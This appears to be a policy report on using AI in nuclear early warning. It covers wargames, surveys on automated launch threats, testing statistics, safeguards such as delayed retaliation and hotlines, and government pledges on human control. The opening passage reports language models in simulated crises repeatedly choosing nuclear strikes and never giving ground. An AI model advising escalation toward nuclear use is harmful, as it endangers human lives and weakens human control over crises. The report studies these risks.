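In both games in the last row, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step, and an accident raised it to all-out war. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an expanded nuclear campaign, so the accident made a nuclear strike much larger but did not start it. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games but never went as far as all-out war.

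In these games, a deadline ended play after a set number of turns, but models had as long to reason on each turn as in an open-ended game. The results therefore do not show that models become reckless when hurried. The deadline left a losing side with nothing to gain by waiting, which is closer to the position of a leader whose missiles are about to be destroyed than to that of an officer with too little time to check an alarm.

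Even that reading is uncertain, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and the difference may partly come from the subject matter of those scenarios. There were also few games, and the 17% seems to be one game in six. The three models have successors, which may behave differently.

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent moved to a less aggressive action only 25% of the time. This isn't an estimate of r, because in some of the other cases the opponent stayed at the same level, but it suggests that language models in this game were poor at ending a chain. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, which fall well short of using the weapons.

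Human leaders may well act differently. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The games are therefore better evidence of the advice a model might give under a deadline than of how a president would act on it. GPT-5.2 looked almost passive in the open-ended games, which is a good reason to test any advisory model both with and without a deadline.

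### Threats to launch automatically

A government might also shorten the decision time on purpose, by announcing that a machine will decide. According to a theory that goes back to Thomas Schelling, a threat becomes more believable when the person making it can no longer back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this theory with two samples of the British public (800 and about 1,060 people) and 117 members of the British parliament.

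Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, President Putin threatened to answer with at least one nuclear weapon. In another, AI would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected such an attack.

| Effect of automating the threat | First public sample | Members of parliament |
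|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12 points higher | no clear difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | lower | about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | no clear difference |

People in the second public sample read a milder description of the automated system. They again found the automated threat more believable, but they were not clearly less willing to defy it.

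Members of parliament thought an automated threat no more likely to lead to nuclear use than a non-automated one, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found it easier to justify backing down to a machine. The evidence that automation makes threats more effective is therefore mixed, though strong enough to suggest that some leader might be tempted to try it. The scenario also favored automation because it stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, whereas a real opponent might doubt that it was.

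These surveys measured what people think of a threat, so they can't show how accurate or fast an automated system would be. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" shows that automation need not mean launching on warning. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the system monitored for radiation, shock waves and changes in air pressure from a nuclear explosion, then checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. A detected explosion is far stronger evidence of an attack than a satellite's report of a launch, and leaders who trust such a system have less reason to fire early.

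The imagined Russian system is much more dangerous because it would launch missiles on a warning alone. In the illustration, a system wired directly to the missiles would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every 27 years. If it had half as much time for each judgement and kept its 99% hit rate, it would raise about nine false alarms a year, and the first would start a nuclear war.

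## The case for and against AI in attack warning, and the proposed safeguards

The dispute is about AI that helps people detect and assess an attack. Hardly anyone wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons in response to its own warning. Most specialists who favour using AI to support human judgement also list its dangers, and many sceptics accept that it could improve detection, so they differ mainly over how large the benefits and dangers would be.

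### How AI could reduce false alarms

The first argument for AI is that it could better tell real attacks from false alarms. Software trained on decades of solar glare, routine launches and sensor faults could recognise them sooner than an officer can. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) expects a model to find patterns faster than people do and to analyse the data more fully, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) thinks better warning systems could reduce the risk of close calls like those of the Cold War.

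Software can also compare more sources than a duty officer can, and it doesn't get tired. People searching for rare targets start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one, whereas a program keeps the threshold its designers chose. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer and more reliable. They think good automation could do the same for nuclear operations and give people more time in a crisis.

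AI might also give earlier warning. Higgins suggests it could help predict how countries will produce, deploy and use nuclear forces. If software detected unusual preparations days before a launch, leaders could revise their estimate of the danger before any alarm.

These arguments are most convincing for familiar causes of false alarms. Aviation and breast screening have many real cases, so people can measure whether automation has helped. Horowitz and colleagues also note that rule-based software works well in predictable settings but often poorly in new ones.

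### How AI could cause more false alarms

Sceptics worry most about events that are missing from the training data. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) write that missile launches are too rare to train warning software easily, and may be too rare to validate it. That seems overstated for launches in general, since tests and space launches are common, but it is true of attacks and new types of missile. Falcone and colleagues warn that software fitted too closely to Russian and Chinese missiles could misclassify a new North Korean one. Developers would fill the gaps with simulations, which depend on intelligence about the adversary's weapons, and that intelligence may be wrong.

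Messmer sees a similar gap between peacetime and crisis. Nuclear crises are rare, and each depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, so a model trained on other data could misread a crisis. Its error rate might then rise during the weeks when leaders are most ready to believe an alarm.

Opacity makes such errors harder to catch. Engineers can trace an alarm from rule-based software back to a rule. Messmer writes that a neural network's decision is hard to understand and not necessarily replicable. Replication is probably the smaller problem, because engineers can usually make a fixed network give the same answer to the same data. But an officer with two minutes can't tell whether the network has reacted to a missile or to a quirk of the sensor. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in that position in 2028. The sergeant's new software no longer shows the kind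 of raw data that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Shanahan is more concerned with how errors spread. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other networks feed into them. If several contain AI, a small mistake in one model could pass into others and grow. It might reach leaders who don't know that AI shaped the assessment they receive, as apparently happened to the commanders who prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026.

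Other critics focus on speed. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that faster operations may endanger human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a similar warning from the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto, who nevertheless accepts that AI might identify threats more accurately.

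In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in using machine learning for nuclear operations. In March 2026, according to Kimball, STRATCOM's commander called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission. He was talking about analyzing large data streams, so the remark doesn't show that machine learning is already used to classify detections as missiles.

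Horowitz and colleagues also expect the countries that most fear losing their ability to retaliate to accept the riskiest automation. If so, the average quality of warning software matters less than its quality in those countries.

### The quantities in dispute

Both sides could accept the same estimate of how well AI recognises glare and faulty sensors and still disagree about whether to adopt it. The number of false alarms that reach leaders also depends on new errors and on the officers who check the alarms:

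false alarms reaching leaders = (old false alarms that remain + new ones that AI causes) × share that officers fail to stop

In the illustration, the system raises 36.5 false alarms in a thousand years. The next table assumes that AI removes 80% of them, leaving 7.3, and that officers always forward 95% of true alarms. All the other inputs are invented.

| Case (illustration) | New false alarms in 1,000 years | Share officers stop | False alarms reaching leaders | Chance that a forwarded alarm is true |
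|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | none | 90% | one in 274 years | 20% |
| AI, few new errors, alert officers | 1 | 90% | one in 1,200 years | 53% |
| AI, few new errors, less effective officers | 1 | 50% | one in 240 years | 18% |
| AI, more new errors, deferential officers | 20 | 30% | one in 52 years | 5% |

In the third row, the weaker human check cancels the software's entire benefit. That could happen even with careful officers, once the software has removed the false alarms that are easiest to recognize.

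If even 1% of errors mislead both types of sensor, an alarm from two sensors that agree is much weaker evidence of an attack. The effect of AI also depends on what governments do with any time it saves. Higgins wants them to use it for checking, while Fausto fears that they will simply decide sooner.

Organisations can use recorded data to measure how many familiar false alarms the software removes, and exercises to estimate, less reliably, how many of the remaining false alarms officers stop. The rate of new errors is much harder to establish, and in the illustration a difference of 19 new errors per thousand years accounts for much of the gap between the hopeful and gloomy cases.

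### How long a convincing test would take

Suppose a system has a false-alarm rate of p per day. If each day is independent, the chance of n days without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a system with a rate of p would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

For a rate of 1 in 10,000 per day, that is about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years.

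| Rate to be shown (illustration) | Chance that an alarm is true at that rate | Test with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per day | 0.3% | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 per day | 2.6% | 82 years |
| One in 1,000 years | 50% | 3,000 years |
| One in 9,000 years | 90% | 27,000 years |

A single false alarm would extend the 82-year test to about 130 years. Even a system whose true rate of false alarms was 1 in 100,000 per day, ten times lower than required, would have a one in four chance of failing the test, with at least one false alarm in 82 years. Developers would also replace the software many times in that period, and each major change would call for new testing.

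Counting hours instead of days doesn't help, because the permitted false-alarm rate per case falls as the number of cases rises. A year without a false alarm can't rule out a rate of about three a year, however many cases that year contains.

Requiring alarms from two sensors could reduce false alarms, but the calculated benefit depends on their errors being independent, which could take centuries to test. Testing both sensors in parallel for eight years could show that each one's false-alarm rate was below 1 in 1,000 per day. If their errors were independent, both would give a false alarm on fewer than one day in a million, and an alarm from both would be at least 73% likely to be true.

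### What archives, simulations and trial runs can add

Archived data is the quickest way to lengthen the record. If a military has kept 40 years of raw sensor readings, it could run new software on them. A run with no false alarms would show that the software's false-alarm rate on data of that kind was below about 1 in 4,900 per day.

However, the developers must not have trained the software on the same readings. If they correct it after each false alarm and run the archive again, they will eventually get a perfect score, but only because they have fitted the software to past data. Readings from old satellites may also be a poor guide to what new ones will record, and the archive can't include types of rocket developed since.

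Simulation can produce a million days of attack-free data overnight, but it covers only the causes of false alarms that its designers thought to include. A designer is unlikely to have simulated the stray test data of 1979 or the faulty chip of 1980 before those incidents. Suppose a simulation gives a false-alarm rate of one in a million per day, which would make an alarm in the illustration 73% likely to be true. If causes missing from the simulation produce one false alarm every 50 years, the alarm is actually less than 5% likely to be true.

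Simulated attacks can also test the hit rate, and the number of tests needed seems much more manageable. About 300 simulated attacks without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the hit rate is above 99%, but only for attacks resembling the simulated ones.

In a trial run, the new software analyzes live data alongside the existing system, but nobody acts on its output. This is a good way to reject a bad system. Software with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 per day would probably produce a false alarm within months. After two years without one, testers could rule out rates above about 1 in 240 per day. Cases where the old and new systems give different results are especially useful, because engineers can study each one to learn which kinds of event the software gets wrong.

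A trial can't show how the software behaves in a nuclear crisis unless one happens, and it doesn't test the officers, who know that the software's alarms don't count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes testing software together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which would give a more realistic estimate of how many false alarms operators would stop. But Shanahan warns that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, and that exercises are necessary but not sufficient.

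Testing can remove many poor systems and correct familiar faults, but it can't establish the very low error rate that would make an alarm believable by itself. A government that adopts AI for warning will have to rely on other safeguards.

### What each safeguard changes

| Safeguard | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors and software | False-alarm rate, especially from shared errors | More missed attacks: 2% instead of 1% in the illustration |
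| Stated probabilities and priors | How far leaders believe an alarm | A guess may look like a measurement |
| Human judgement recorded before the AI output | Likelihood ratio of the officer's check | Some of the decision time |
| Separate thresholds for separate responses | Hit rate and false-alarm rate for each response | A strict launch threshold misses more attacks: 18% in the illustration |
| Delayed retaliation | Decision time and the harm done by waiting | Loss of some missiles, and perhaps weaker deterrence |
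| Fail-safe reviews | Rate of unfamiliar and shared errors | Money, slower upgrades and wider access to secrets |
| Hotlines | Chance that one alert provokes another | Time, and an opening for lies |
| Launch notification | False alarms caused by real rockets | An attacker could announce an attack as a test |

Higgins suggests two independent checks: several algorithms trained on different data sets, and a warning system that still works if the AI fails. Using different training data protects against a flaw in one set but not against a sensor error, because every algorithm then receives the same false reading. Keeping a system that works without AI means paying for two systems and training officers on both.

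Stating a prior would separate two judgements that a word like "high" combines: how likely an attack was before the alarm, and how strongly the reading points to one. Intelligence staff could record each morning how likely they thought an attack was. If an alarm came, leaders would see that figure, which the alarm couldn't have influenced, beside the reading's likelihood ratio. In the illustration, priors ranging from 1 in 365,000 to 1 in 10,000 per day would make an alarm between 2.6% and 50% likely to be true. Such a range may frustrate a president, but a single figure would conceal real disagreement. Officials might also inflate the daily figure to avoid blame for a missed attack.

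In attack warning, the AI's alarm normally comes before any human judgement, so recording an independent judgement would require a second officer who assesses the sensor data without seeing the AI's conclusion. Suppose this officer recognises 95% of real attacks and correctly dismisses 90% of the AI's false alarms. If the officer sees no attack, the chance that an alarm is true falls from 2.6% to 0.15% on a quiet day, and from 91% to 36% in an acute crisis. If the officer saw the AI's answer and copied it, the chance would stay at 2.6% or 91%. The check requires extra staff, perhaps a minute or two, and software that still shows the raw data.

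Separate thresholds let a weak alarm start further checks without bringing missiles closer to launch. The steps between those checks and a launch still carry a risk. A rival may notice bombers dispersing or submarines leaving port and find these moves threatening, even if officers regard them as mild precautions.

### Delaying retaliation

Falcone and colleagues recommend replacing launch on warning with "decide under attack", a policy proposed by Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but it would stand if an attack killed the president or cut communications. The president could also prepare missiles and submarines but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid alarming the other side.

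The delay reduces the harm of not launching at once. Suppose a president considers a mistaken launch as bad as failing to launch promptly during a real attack, and so would launch if an attack were more than 50% likely. If a later strike could achieve nine-tenths as much as a prompt one, failing to launch promptly would do only a tenth as much harm. A prompt launch would then make sense only if an attack were more than about 91% likely.

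How much a country loses by waiting depends on which weapons would survive. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis suggesting that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before, because many Russian silos would already be empty. These assumptions are favourable, and they describe a country with a large and varied arsenal. A country with a few missiles in known places could lose most of them, and its rival might find a first strike more tempting. The countries that Horowitz and colleagues expect to accept the riskiest automation therefore have the most to lose by waiting.

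Falcone and colleagues also acknowledge that an adversary could fake an attack on several systems, provoke the delayed order, and then disrupt communications so that the cancellation never arrived. They reply that other channels would still work, since no real attack would have destroyed them.

That reply is reasonable, but a president might give a delayed order on weaker evidence because it seemed reversible. If the president in the illustration gave a delayed order after every alarm from a single sensor, and 1 cancellation in 1,000 failed, a mistaken strike would occur about once in 27,000 years. If the president instead launched promptly, but only when two fully independent sensors agreed, a mistaken strike would occur about once in 274,000 years. Delay is safer only if cancellation is extremely reliable or presidents demand strong evidence for the delayed order too.

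### Reviews and communication between rivals

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to include AI in fail-safe reviews, which it describes as independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental or unauthorised use. Past reviews could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but both assumptions may be false for AI. People who build advanced models rarely understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

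A review can look for the conditions that make an error likely, even when the error happens once in centuries and so can't be measured. Reviewers could check whether satellite and radar software share training data, or whether an AI summary enters an assessment without a label. Shanahan wants leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. That rule would be easy to adopt and would give commanders a reason to ask for the original evidence.

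Higgins proposes stronger crisis channels between governments, with a focus on AI. A hotline's value depends on what the caller can prove. A denial alone is almost no evidence of innocence, because a government that had attacked would probably deny it too. If 90% of attackers and all innocent governments would deny an attack, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. An explanation that the other side can check, such as the planned path of a test rocket or a visible order for bombers to return, is much stronger evidence. A call might also stop one side's precautions from provoking the other's. But it uses up decision time, and an attacker could call to cause delay.

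Launch notification works earlier, by telling officers in advance about real launches such as the Soviet exercise near the Kuril Islands and the Norwegian research rocket. If half the false alarms in the illustration came from real rockets, and notices let officers recognise 90% of those, the chance that an alarm is true would rise from 2.6% to 4.7%. The notice has to reach the people watching the sensors, who still have to check that the rocket follows the announced path, because an attacker could use a notice as cover.

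### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not binding. It also covers only the decision, so a president who chose to launch because AI had mistaken a harmless event for an attack would not have broken it.

US legislation also concentrates on launch. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must still require "positive human actions", whatever role AI plays. That wording concerns what happens after the decision, and warning comes before it.

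In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France made an older, broader promise of human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Warning clearly informs such decisions. But Shanahan notes that the paper doesn't mention AI, and that similar wording appeared in a draft of the US declaration on military AI but not in the final version.

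On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems" in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which AI in those systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. The resolution doesn't name early warning, but the Federation of American Scientists includes it in the American term for these systems. The demand would cover early warning under that definition, though a government with a narrower one could disagree.

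According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted for the resolution, 9 voted against it and 44 abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. The resolution quoted Britain and France's promise on "informing and executing" decisions, but both countries voted against it.

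A vote against the resolution doesn't prove that a government wants less human control. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to "a global governance regime" for AI, but that objection concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general.

Even a promise that clearly covered warning would be hard to verify, because outsiders can't see how a country's officers use their software. The phrase "human control" is also vague. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what it means when leaders depend on AI assessments or have too little time to question them. In the table of the disputed quantities, humans keep control in every row, yet the chance that a forwarded alarm is true ranges from 5% to 53%. A commitment to keep two sensor assessments separate, or to show officers the raw data, would address warning more directly.

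Diplomacy in 2026 produced little that bound nuclear-armed states. The year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that their declaration names early-warning systems as one area where AI could raise the risk. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that conference.
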